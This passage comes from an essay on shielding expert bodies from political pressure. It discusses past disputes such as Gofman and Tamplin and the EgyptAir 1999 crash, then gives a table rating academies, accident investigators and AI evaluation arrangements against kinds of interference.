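Independent experts make mistakes, and protecting them from ministers also protects their errors. Gofman and Tamplin overstated their case. The American biosecurity board reversed itself on the bird flu papers within months. After an EgyptAir flight crashed off Massachusetts in 1999, American investigators attributed it to the relief co-pilot's actions, while Egyptian authorities blamed a mechanical fault.

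Letting others check the experts' work helps, whereas making the experts answer to the government would not have settled any of these disputes. The board published its dissenters' reasons, and the aviation rules let a country that disagrees attach its comments to the final report. The Academy could correct Gofman and Tamplin because they had published their assumptions. Experts need independence only for the finding, and the decision that follows belongs to people whom voters or courts can hold responsible.

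The table rates each arrangement against four kinds of pressure. The ratings are judgements based on the records above, and they assume a government that obeys its own courts. For the newer AI arrangements, they are forecasts.

| Arrangement | Steering the question | Withholding the result | Discrediting or dismissing people | Selective publication | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National academy | No | Mostly | Yes | Partly | The sponsor can cancel a study |
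| UNSCEAR | Partly | Only if others hold the evidence | Partly | Yes | It cannot inspect |
| Accident investigators | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | A state can hide evidence or delay the report |
| Cleared outside reviewers | Only if Congress appoints them | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Officials edit the summary |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | No | Mostly | Partly | It has no access to unpublished results |
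| METR and similar evaluators | Partly | No | Mostly | Partly | Companies can end access |
| Illinois audits | No | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Developers write the rules and hire the auditor |
| Federal clearinghouse | Partly | Partly | From companies, not from a president | Mostly | Companies can stay out |
| Whistleblower laws | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | They cannot reveal a test that nobody ran |
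| Joint work with a rival | Partly | Partly | No | Mostly | It leaves out the most dangerous abilities |
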